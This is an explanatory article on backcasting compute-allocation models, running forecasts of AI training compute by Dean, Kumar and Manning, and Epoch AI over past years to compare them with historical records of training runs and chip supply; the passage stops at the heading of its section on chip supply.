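# Backcasting compute-allocation models to test forecasts of AI training compute

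## What it means to backcast a compute-allocation model

A compute-allocation model starts with the computing power available worldwide for AI and divides it among developers, then among their uses for it, and finally among individual training runs. Forecasters use these models to predict how large the biggest training runs will become, or how many AI models will exceed a given size. Backcasting such a model means running it over past years and comparing its output with the historical record.

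Backcasting a compute-allocation model means running it on the chip stocks and developer shares of a past year, such as 2020 or 2022, and checking whether it yields training runs of the size that developers carried out that year. This tests the forecasting procedure now, whereas a forecast for 2028 cannot be checked until 2028 is over and the data are available. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) left 2024 out of the data used to fit its forecast because the public database it relied on runs some months behind the release of new models.

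### Training compute, H100-equivalents and frontier runs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly a single addition or multiplication. Large models take so many that forecasters write the totals as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is one OOM larger than a run of 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of three is about half an OOM.

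The supply side needs another unit, because a stock of chips is a capacity to compute, not an amount of computing done. In *Compute Forecast*, the computing-power supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) uses H100-equivalents (H100e). He expresses each chip's processing performance as a number of H100s, the Nvidia processor widely used in 2024. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Nvidia's later B200 performs 2.5 × 10^15, so it counts as 2.5 H100e.

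Running time and efficiency connect the two units. If a developer runs 100,000 H100s for four months, about 10^7 seconds, at 30% of their peak performance, the run uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Dean's figure for a single large OpenAI run in 2024. Dean's unit excludes chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100, a threshold he set just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. This hardly affects a forecast, but anyone who backcasts the model to 2020 has to account for the excluded older chips that developers trained on then.

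A frontier run is the largest training run of its time, or one of the few largest, depending on the stated rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out. Kumar and Manning use the single largest model of each year, which for 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A series of single largest runs varies more from year to year than a top-five series, because one unusually large run sets the value for a whole year. Some figures in the record are estimates rather than measurements. When a developer has published no details of a run, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark results.

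### Why anyone forecasts compute

Governments have attached legal duties to training compute. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

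The threshold has stayed the same while training runs have grown. Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval). An office that can supervise 30 models may not be able to supervise 300. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update as of April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

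Other forecasters use compute figures to predict what AI systems will be able to do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) consider the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete at a given reliability. In their model, the growth rate of this length is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they project that agents will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extension of the past trend would suggest. Any error in the compute forecast carries over into a forecast of this kind.

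### Extending a trend and deriving a run from supply

The simplest way to forecast the compute of a frontier training run is to measure how fast such runs have grown and assume they will keep growing at that rate. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year over the past decade. If the largest run one year uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, growth of 4.5 times a year gives 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP the next year and about 8 × 10^26 the year after.

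This calculation leaves out chips, money and electricity, so a shortage of any of them cannot change its result. Forecasters have to account for such limits separately. For example, an early version of the median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had a training cluster worth roughly $300 billion in 2030. The researchers then added up the electricity that all the training runs in the forecast would need, found the total too high, and cut the cluster to $200 billion.

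A compute-allocation model includes the limits from the start. For the first training run in his scenario (October 2024 to May 2025), Dean assumes a world stock of 10 million H100e. He gives the leading company 6% of it (the developer share) and assigns 40% of that company's compute to training. This leaves 240,000 H100e, which produce about 10^27 FLOP over several months. The calculation does not use the past growth rate of training runs.

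Dean projects forward by letting the factors change over time. He expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so the world stock grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows 3.4-fold.

Suppose two forecasters agree on how much compute the largest training run used in 2024 and work backwards to 2020. One assumes that compute grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and divides the 2024 figure by about 130. The other assumes a factor of 4.5 and divides by about 410, so their figures for 2020 differ by a factor of about three.

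This is not evidence against Dean's forecast, because his rates are for 2025 to 2027 and supply may well have grown faster before then. Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that draws on Dean's, has world compute growth slowing from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031. A fair backcast therefore keeps the model's structure and replaces the future rates with past supply and past shares. The shares need as much care as the supply, because Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If so, a model that holds the leader's share constant will understate the growth of frontier runs even if its supply figures are right.

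The final step, from total training compute to the largest run, leaves even more room for error. Kumar and Manning define the largest-model share (LMS) as the largest run's fraction of all compute used that year to train released models. In the database, it was 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. For past years, they let it vary between 5% and 50%. Their total for 2023 is 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, so that year's largest run could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range of one OOM, even if the total were exact. Gemini Ultra used 37% of the total. Dean describes his sections on chip production and on distribution among companies as informed forecasts, and his section on what companies do with their compute as a best guess.

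A trend line fitted to data from 2017 to 2023 reproduces the average growth over those years, so only later data can really test it. A supply model may not reproduce that growth, because each of its factors can look reasonable while their product grows at half or twice the recorded rate. Running the model over the same years shows whether this happens.

In practice the forecasts mix the two. Kumar and Manning have compute for all AI work growing 4.1 times a year, an average in which Dean's 3.4 has three times the weight of 6.3, the growth in total training compute that they measured for 2017 to 2023. It is not obvious that the 3.4 belongs there. In Dean's text of April 2025 it is the growth of the leading company's compute, including that company's rising share, and the figure for the world is 2.25. (Kumar and Manning cite a 2024 version, which may have defined the share differently.)

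Epoch AI's model calculates the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run, as a supply model would. But its researchers derived the investment trend from the trend in training compute, to make the median scenario continue the compute trend. A backcast of that scenario would therefore reproduce the growth rate used to build it. A match with the historical record is weaker evidence for a model the more of the recorded growth the modeller has already built into its inputs.

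### Backcasting in futures studies

Running a model over past years is called hindcasting in climate science and backtesting in finance. Kumar and Manning "retrodict" their model for 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI "backtested" its model by fitting it to data up to 2019 or 2022 and then predicting the model counts for 2024. "Backtest" tends to imply such a cut-off date, whereas "backcast", "hindcast" and "retrodiction" can apply whether or not the modeller had already used data from the years being predicted. None of these terms implies that the whole model was tested. Epoch AI's backtest extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it again from hardware investment, so it did not test that derivation.

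In futures studies, "backcasting" means a different method. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for scenarios 20 to 100 years ahead, with environment and development problems in mind. The analyst picks a desirable future and works back from it to the present to learn whether it is physically feasible. In a passage reproduced by The Cynefin Co, Robinson calls the method "explicitly normative" and distinguishes it from asking which futures are likely. For AI, an analyst might start from a 2040 in which every large training run has an outside inspector and work out what would have to happen first. This would not test a forecast, and there is no record to compare the result with.

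### Two senses of calibration

The ambiguity of "calibration" causes more trouble because both of its senses appear in work on compute forecasts. In one sense, modellers calibrate a parameter by setting it so that the model agrees with data. Kumar and Manning use this sense when they suggest that future work could calibrate the largest-model share as more data comes in.

Forecasters use the word "calibrated" to describe probabilities. A person is well calibrated if the things they give a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten, and a set of 90% intervals is well calibrated if about nine in ten of them contain the true value. Epoch AI presumably meant this when it described its backtest as a check on "calibration and generalisation", though it reports average errors in the number of models, which measure accuracy more than calibration.

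A modeller can calibrate a model closely to data from 2020–2023 and still assign badly calibrated probabilities to outcomes in 2028. These two kinds of calibration are easiest to confuse when the modeller uses the same few years to fit the model and to test its probabilities, because intervals whose width was set using those years will usually contain the values observed in them.

### The steps of the test

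1. Name the quantity that the model should reproduce, with its rule: the largest run of each year, the top five, or the number of models above 10^25 FLOP.
2. Write the model so that every input can take a value for each past year.
3. Choose the historical record and note which version of it is in use.
4. Pick an anchor year, in which the model's level takes an observed or estimated value.
5. Decide which inputs receive their true past values and which the model must produce by itself.
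6. Run the model over the chosen years without adjusting it on the way.
7. Compare growth rates, the level in each year, and how often the recorded value falls inside the stated interval.
8. Repeat the comparison on years whose data played no part in building the model.

A modeller has to choose the target, record, anchor year and inputs before running the model. There are only a handful of years to match, and the largest-model share alone can vary by an order of magnitude, so a modeller who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a combination that fits.

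## Writing the model so that it can be run over past years

In its general form, a compute-allocation model is a single multiplication:

largest run = world compute × developer share × fraction used for training × fraction of that in one run

World compute here means all the computing done for AI in a year, in FLOP. The last factor is the share of the leading developer's training compute that goes to its largest run. To run the equation over past years, a modeller needs a value for every factor in each year.

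Supply estimates usually count chips, so the modeller has to convert chips to FLOP. One H100 running for a year at 30% of its peak performs about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP. In Dean's figures for 2024, the world stock rises from 4 million H100e to 8.5 million, which averages about 6.25 million. OpenAI used 250,000 of them on average, or 4%. It used 40% of that compute for training, about 10^27 FLOP, and its largest run took about a third of the training compute. Multiplying the average stock by these three shares gives about 33,000 H100e running all year, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for the largest run.

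A modeller can easily mishandle the length of a run. The largest run used 100,000 of OpenAI's 250,000 chips, or 40%, but only for four months, so it took about 13% of the year's compute. Entering 40% as the annual fraction would make the run three times too large.

Dates can cause errors of the same size. OpenAI had 4% of the average stock in 2024 but about 5% at the end of the year, when Dean estimates it had 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI found an average delay of ten months between the release of a new Nvidia chip and the publication of models trained on it. If compute grows 3.4-fold a year, it grows 2.8-fold in ten months. A backcast that compares one year's chips with the models published that year may be off by that factor even if all its shares are right.

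The equation is true by definition, so if all four factors are exact, their product must equal the largest run. A backcast can therefore show that estimates of the factors, or of how they change over time, are inconsistent with one another, but it cannot refute the equation.

### Growth factors multiply

The largest run grows at the product of its factors' growth rates, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. In Dean's forecast, growth in the world stock adds 0.35 OOM a year and growth in the leading company's share adds 0.18, for a total of 0.53. A backcast in this form shows how much of the recorded growth must come from each factor.

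Small errors compound quickly. If a modeller sets the yearly growth multiplier for each of the four factors 10% too high, the calculated run is 46% too large after one year and 4.6 times the correct size after four.

A constant factor does not affect the growth rate. Dean keeps the fraction used for training at about 40% through 2026. If he had chosen 20% or 80%, the forecast run would be half or twice as large in every year but would grow at the same rate. Only a comparison of forecast and observed levels can therefore test the 40%, and only if the modeller has not scaled the forecast to match the observed level in an anchor year, because that scaling cancels the constant.

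Three of the four factors are fractions, so they cannot exceed one. A developer share of 5% that grows 1.5-fold a year would reach 100% in a little over seven years, so this growth must eventually slow. There is also no strong reason to expect that the share grew at the same rate in the past. For a backcast, it is better to enter a separate share for each year than a starting share and a fixed growth rate.

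### A check against hardware

The product of four uncertain shares can come out at a size that no machine of the time could have trained. To check this, the modeller can calculate the run directly from the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the equation

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × duration × utilisation

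where utilisation is the fraction of peak performance that the chips achieve in practice. For Dean's run of 2024 (100,000 H100s for four months at 30% utilisation), the result is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which agrees with the product of the shares.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dean chose a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP partly to match OpenAI's past scaling trend and partly because OpenAI appeared to have one cluster of about 100,000 H100s. The check shows that his units are consistent and that the run was physically possible, but it doesn't confirm that the run took place.

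The size of a run depends on utilisation, duration and number format as well as the number of chips. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20 to 60% and the usual duration of leading runs at two to four months. Within those ranges, 100,000 H100s can produce from 1 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic widens the range further, because it roughly doubles a chip's peak performance.

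Llama 3.1 405B allows a better test because details of its training run are published. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s. The usual way to calculate training compute without hardware data is to multiply active parameters by training tokens (pieces of text) and by six, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model. At 30 to 40% utilisation, Meta's chips would have needed 67 to 90 days to do that much work, which is within the usual range. Erben and colleagues report that this method and the hardware-based one typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two. A backcast cannot be expected to match individual runs more closely than that.

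The size of known clusters also limits how large a training run could have been in past years. According to Erben and colleagues, GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100s, and xAI's Memphis installation was the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. If a backcast produces a run for 2022 that would have needed 100,000 H100s for four months, at least one of the model's allocation shares is too high.

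### From the chip stock to a training run

Dean's model follows the identity most closely. It begins with chip production, which he splits into chip efficiency (growing 1.35-fold a year) and the quantity of chips (1.65-fold). He derives the second rate from two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory. He assumes raw capacity for each doubles every year, then divides that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

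Production adds to a stock, from which old chips drop out after about four years:

stock this year = stock last year + production − retirements

Production and stock need not grow at the same rate. In Dean's figures, production rose from 2 million H100e in 2023 to 5 million in 2024, a factor of 2.5, while the stock grew by a factor of 2.1. A modeller who extends the stock backwards at the growth rate of production will get too few chips in the early years. Entering each year's production and adding it up is safer.

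Using recorded shipments would make the supply side of the backcast more accurate, but it would skip the step where bottlenecks limit production. Packaging capacity reportedly grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, much faster than the rate Dean uses for later years. To test his account of supply, a modeller would have to enter past packaging and memory capacity and calculate production from them.

The model uses the stock to derive five training runs, named after the fictional AI systems in *AI 2027*. The table shows the product of his inputs at 30% utilisation, counting the first and last months of each period in full.

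| Run | World stock (H100e) | Developer share | Fraction for training | Months | Product (FLOP) | Dean's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 8 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 8 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 12 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Agent-3 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 6 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^28 (added) |
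| Agent-4 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 5 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^28 (added) |

The products match his rounded figures well, except for the first, which is 50% larger than his. The calculation leaves out the fourth factor, the fraction of training compute that goes into one run. This is equivalent to setting it to 1, with all of the company's training compute during the period going into one model. For 2024, Dean instead describes one large pre-training run alongside a good deal of other training, which puts the fraction at about 0.3. Applying the table's method to earlier years therefore gives runs about three times larger than applying his description of 2024. The 2024 description suits a backcast better because the historical record lists individual models.

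Two other inputs also vary within his forecast. The developer share grows 1.5-fold a year in the summary but 1.4-fold in the section on training runs, and utilisation is 40% in one place and 30% in another. Over four years, using the lower growth rate reduces total growth from 130-fold to about 100-fold. The choice of utilisation changes the level of compute by a third. A modeller should choose one value for each input before running the model.

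Dean gives few values for earlier years. His stock figures start at the end of 2022, when he assumes about 2 million H100e existed, and he does not divide that total among earlier years. His developer shares and training fractions begin in 2024. The closest he comes to an earlier share is an estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2022. GPT-4's training in the middle of that year cost about $100 million. If that was 20 to 40% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year, the company spent $250 million to $500 million on compute, compared with $5.4 billion in 2024. Dean reports the resulting increase of 11 to 22 times as a yearly rate, but it took place over two years, so spending grew by a factor of 3.3 to 4.6 per year.

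### From total training compute to model counts

Kumar and Manning do not model a leading developer. They project the compute for all AI work, take the part that goes to training, and divide this total directly among models. The largest-model share does the work of several factors in the identity at once:

largest run = total training compute × LMS

This needs fewer inputs than Dean's method, but it makes a failure harder to trace. If the calculated run is too small, the leading developer might have had more of the world's compute than the model implies, or it might have put more of its compute into one run, and the LMS does not separate the two.

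The rest of the model determines how many smaller models there are. Let m be a model's training compute divided by that of the year's largest model, so that m = 0.1 means a tenth of the largest. Let A(m) be the cumulative share, the fraction of the year's training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller. Kumar and Manning treat the relation between the two as a straight line on logarithmic axes:

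log A(m) = k log m + b

All models together use all the compute, so A(1) = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which means that b must be zero too, and the equation becomes

A(m) = m^k

The exponent k is the allocation gradient. With k = 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest get a tenth of the compute, and models up to a hundredth get a hundredth. A higher k leaves less for small models. Kumar and Manning let k vary between 0.9 and 1.1. They divide the range of sizes into bins, use A(m) to calculate each bin's compute, and then sample models from each bin to account for that compute.

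The number of models in a bin is its compute divided by the size of a typical model in it. Take k = 1 and the bin from a tenth of the largest model up to the largest. It receives 1 − 0.1 = 90% of the compute. The middle of the bin on a logarithmic scale is 0.316 times the largest model, and the largest model itself uses a fraction LMS of the total. The number of models is therefore

0.9 / (0.316 × LMS) ≈ 2.85 / LMS

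This gives 57 models within one OOM of the largest at an LMS of 0.05, and about 6 at an LMS of 0.5. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of k and for the bin below.

| k | Compute in the top OOM | Models in the top OOM, LMS 0.05 | Models in the top OOM, LMS 0.5 | Models in the next OOM, LMS 0.05 | Models in the next OOM, LMS 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87% | 55 | 5.5 | 70 | 7.0 |
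| 1.0 | 90% | 57 | 5.7 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 1.1 | 92% | 58 | 5.8 | 46 | 4.6 |

Near the frontier, k hardly affects the count of models, while the LMS changes it tenfold. Further down, k matters more, and moving it from one end of its range to the other changes the count in the second bin by about half. A backcast that counts only models close to the largest is therefore a very weak test of k.

The sampling rule also affects the number of models. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model in the top bin is 0.39 times the largest, rather than 0.316, because the bigger models pull the average up. The count then falls to 2.30 / LMS, which gives 46 and 5 models instead of 57 and 6. Two backcasts of the same equations can therefore differ by a fifth because of the sampling rule alone.

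For counts above a fixed threshold, the LMS has two opposing effects. A higher LMS means a larger top model, which lifts more of the distribution over the threshold, but it also leaves less compute for other models. With the 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, k = 1 and evenly spread sizes, the expected number of models above 10^25 FLOP is

ln(largest run / 10^25) / LMS

At an LMS of 0.05, the largest run is only 6.75 × 10^24 FLOP, so no model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The number of models above the threshold peaks at about 5 when the LMS is 0.2 and falls to 3.8 at 0.5. It changes so little between 0.15 and 0.5 that a backcast with the right number for 2023 is almost no evidence about the LMS. The number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest would have been a sensitive test.

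A modeller can take the LMS of a past year from the database. The recorded values of 46% for 2020, 15% for 2022 and 37% for 2023 imply about 6, 19 and 8 models within one OOM of the largest, which the modeller can compare with the number recorded. Kumar and Manning misprint some percentages, both in their table of past years and in the toy example that illustrates the allocation. The preprint's submission history lists only one version, from April 2025. Anyone who reproduces the model should calculate the percentages from the FLOP figures. In the allocation with k = 1, successive OOMs should receive 90%, 9% and 0.9% of the compute.

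### From investment to the largest run

Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, from the largest run to the total. It calculates the largest run as

largest run = investment × price-performance × duration

Investment is the purchase cost of the training cluster, including servers and networking. Price-performance is the number of operations per second the hardware achieves for each dollar, with utilisation included.

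The median scenario starts from a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. An H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. At $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If they run for 100 days at 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second, they perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the same as Dean's figure for 2024. Both forecasts start from what was known about the largest clusters of the time, so a large difference would have been surprising.

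In the projection, price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year and runs lengthen by about 13% a year. The researchers set investment growth at about 3.1-fold a year because that is the rate needed for the largest run to grow 4.6-fold. A backcast therefore needs an investment series from another source. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth of AI development budgets at around two to three times a year. Combined with the other two rates, this gives compute growth of 2.9 to 4.4 times a year, a little short of 4.6. But the 13% is a forecast, and runs may have lengthened faster in the past. At 31% a year, the upper end of the researchers' estimate of the historical trend, compute growth would be 3.4 to 5.1 times a year. The separate estimates are compatible with the recorded growth but too imprecise to confirm it.

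Chip counts may be a better input than budgets. Epoch AI finds that larger quantities of hardware have probably contributed most to the growth in compute used for frontier training runs since 2018, ahead of longer runs and better chips. If a developer has published the number and type of chips it used, a modeller can enter them directly into the hardware equation without using prices.

For the smaller models, Epoch AI uses an empirical distribution instead of an equation like A(m) = m^k. The researchers fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, measured how far each model lay above or below it, and rescaled these distances so that the largest run equals 1. They then reshape the distribution to contain a chosen number of models above 10% of the largest run, and draw from it the number of models they expect that year. The shape of the distribution varied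 between years without a clear trend. Using the 2017 distribution instead of the 2010 one changes the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

This method outputs total training compute. In the median scenario, the total is about five times the largest run, which is equivalent to an LMS of 0.2. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year within one OOM of the largest between 2025 and 2028. By the formula 2.85 / LMS, this also corresponds to an LMS of about 0.2.

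The two forecasts still differ on the number of models near the frontier. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, after growth of 11% a year, which implies six or seven in 2025 and nine in 2028. Its historical median is three. In Kumar and Manning's allocation, three models would require an LMS of 0.95, far outside the range they allow. Both forecasts count models relative to the largest run to date, but Epoch AI includes only notable models with known training compute, which could explain some of the gap. Still, this is one of the few quantities in the historical record on which the two forecasts clearly differ.

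### Inputs, testable outputs and missing values

The table lists what each model needs, what a historical record can test, and which inputs have no past values in the published forecast.

| Model | Inputs | Outputs that a record can test | Inputs without past values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chip efficiency; chip production; initial stock; developer share; fraction used for training; utilisation; length of run | World chip stock; leading company's compute and spending; its largest run | Yearly stock before the end of 2022; developer share and training fraction before 2024 (not given by Dean) |
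| Kumar and Manning | Compute for all AI work; fraction used for training; LMS; k | Total training compute; largest run; models above a threshold; models within one OOM of the largest | Compute for all AI work and the fraction used for training (the database covers training only) |
| Epoch AI | Investment; price-performance; duration; number of notable models; number near the frontier; distribution of compute | Largest run; models above a threshold; models near the frontier; total training compute | Investment, as a series independent of training compute |

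A backcast can still be run when an input is missing. For Kumar and Manning's model, the modeller can take total training compute from the database and test only how it is divided among AI models. This conditional backcast does not test their projection of AI compute. For Dean's model, the modeller needs each developer's share from company accounts, cloud contracts or known clusters. Where these sources give only a range, the modeller should run the model at both ends, because a single middle value would make the result look more certain than it is.

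Except in the anchor year, the modeller should estimate a missing developer share from evidence other than the training run that the model is supposed to reproduce. Given the world stock and the largest run of 2021, some developer share always makes the two sides of the identity equal. A model that uses that share will reproduce 2021 perfectly, whatever the stock was, and a model with one adjustable share per year can reproduce any series of training runs. Solving for the share is reasonable in the anchor year because that year is used to set the model's level.

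## Choosing the historical record to test against

A backcast needs a historical record of the training runs that the model should reproduce and another of the chips that developers had in each past year. Both records consist largely of estimates, and a modeller can choose between several versions of each, which can determine the result of the test. For example, a backcast in which the largest run grows 3.4-fold a year agrees with one published trend for frontier models (3.3-fold a year from 2018) but falls well short of another (5-fold a year since 2020), although both trends come from the same database. Over four years, the two trends differ by a factor of about five.

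### The database of training runs

Kumar and Manning, like Epoch AI's own forecasters, use the Notable Models data from Epoch AI's public database. A model counts as notable if it meets any of five criteria: more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million (in 2023 dollars), more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, or clear historical significance. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of compute trends doesn't list the cost criterion, so the rule appears to have changed. The cost criterion lets expensive models enter the record at release, before they have collected citations.

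The full database held over 3,000 models in September 2025 and over 3,700 in November 2026, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's dated list of its research. A backcast can use far fewer of them. Kumar and Manning found about 450 notable models from 2010 to 2024 with a compute estimate, and fitted their model to the 296 from 2017 to 2023.

Epoch AI labels each compute estimate by its likely error. "Confident" values should lie within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. If a modeller calculates growth over four years from only the first and last runs, and the last value is wrong by a factor of 3, true growth of 5-fold a year comes out as 3.8-fold or 6.6-fold. A trend fitted to dozens of models is less affected, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

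### Growth rates by rule and period

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to models released between 2010 and May 2024 and repeated the fit for different groups and periods.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 | 2.7–3.8 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 | 1.5–11.8 |
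| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 | 5.9–8.0 |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo | from 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Top ten, with AlphaGo | from 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown four to five times a year. For the largest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, it found growth of 5, 5 and 7 times a year respectively, with wide intervals. As a further check, it extrapolated from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of four times a year gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and five times a year gives 8 × 10^25. Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25.

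The rate of 9.5 is the wrong target for a backcast of frontier runs, because language models started far below the largest AI systems of 2017 and caught up with them around 2020. After that, growth among the top ten language models was about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in the overall top ten slowed around 2018, so a backcast over 2020 to 2024 should not have to match the rate of 5.3 for the whole period since 2010. A very short period does not help either, because almost any model would fit an interval as wide as 1.5 to 11.8.

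The number of models in the frontier group matters less. Epoch AI tried every size from the top model alone to the top twenty and found fairly stable growth rates. Its current figure, from *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), uses the top five. The training compute of these frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months, and has grown about 10,000-fold in total. Growth of that size takes a little under six years at this rate, so the trend seems to be based mainly on models released up to about 2025.

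A growth rate calculated from two record holders is much less stable than a fitted trend. Training compute grew 167-fold from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Counting the interval as three calendar years, 2020 to 2023, gives 5.5-fold growth a year, but the models came out about three and a half years apart, which gives 4.3-fold. Ending the series a year later lowers the rate to 3.4-fold, because the largest model of 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-4o, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Gemini Ultra. The record then rose past 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 with xAI's Grok-3, so a test that stops in December 2024 ends on a plateau.

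### Total training compute

Kumar and Manning measured 6.3-fold yearly growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023, so their figure should be compared with a compute-allocation model's total rather than its largest training run. Over four years, that rate gives a factor of about 1,600, compared with 625 for the frontier trend of 5-fold yearly growth.

The largest model's share of total compute links growth in the total to growth in the largest run, so the two rates can be checked against each other. If the total grew 6.3-fold a year between the end points, it grew about 62,500-fold in six years. Gemini Ultra accounted for 37% of the total in 2023, and the largest model of 2017 cannot have accounted for more than 100%. The largest run must therefore have grown at least 23,000-fold, or 5.3-fold a year. This is well above Epoch AI's 4.2 for the top ten from 2018, probably in part because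 Kumar and Manning removed the AlphaGo systems, which lowers the 2017 level. Combining 6.3 for the total with 4.2 for the largest run over the same six years would imply a largest-model share above 100% in 2017.

### Missing models and doubtful dates

Kumar and Manning left out 2024 because of a reporting lag that mainly affects small models, few of which appeared in their plots for that year. A small model often qualifies as notable only through citations, and reaching 1,000 citations can take years. Epoch AI compared its database with a copy a year older and found that the number of models starts to fall earlier in the older copy. The count of notable models with known compute has declined slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to gaps in the data. The figures for 2022 and 2023 were therefore probably incomplete too when Kumar and Manning used them in April 2025. A modeller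 can measure the lag by running the same backcast on two dated copies of the database. Large runs are less affected because Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release.

Many smaller models never enter the notable data at all. In Epoch AI's 2025 count, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate, about a quarter of the 324. Counts at that level are therefore a poor target. The gap also distorts the allocation gradient k, because a record with too few small models makes compute look more concentrated in large ones than it was. Kumar and Manning tried a lower gradient as a possible correction. With k between 0.5 and 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 1.1, their median forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 359. (Their table for the intermediate range, 0.7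 to 0.9, repeats the figures of another table exactly, presumably by mistake.)

Secrecy is the bigger problem near the frontier. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models for 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. If some of the other 26 were large, the recorded compute total for 2023 is too low and the largest model's 37% share is too high. Developers have published fewer details since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The years 2020 to 2023 are better for a backcast than later years, even though they are further from the forecast period.

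The modeller also has to choose whether to remove outliers. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because, unlike most modern AI systems, they used most of their training compute to simulate games for data. That is reasonable for a trend meant to describe large language models, but the case is weaker for a compute-allocation model, which is supposed to account for the work Google's chips did, including those simulations. Excluding the two systems changes the growth rate from 3.3 to 4.2, so the modeller should at least run the test with and without them.

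The database dates a model by its release, so the delay between chips and published models affects this record too. GPT-4 appears under March 2023, eight or nine months after OpenAI trained it. The level for 2024 is even less certain, because Dean's OpenAI run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP used eight times the training compute of GPT-4o, the largest 2024 release in the database. The starting value of a backcast anchored in 2024 can therefore differ eightfold depending on which figure is used.

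### The record of chip supply

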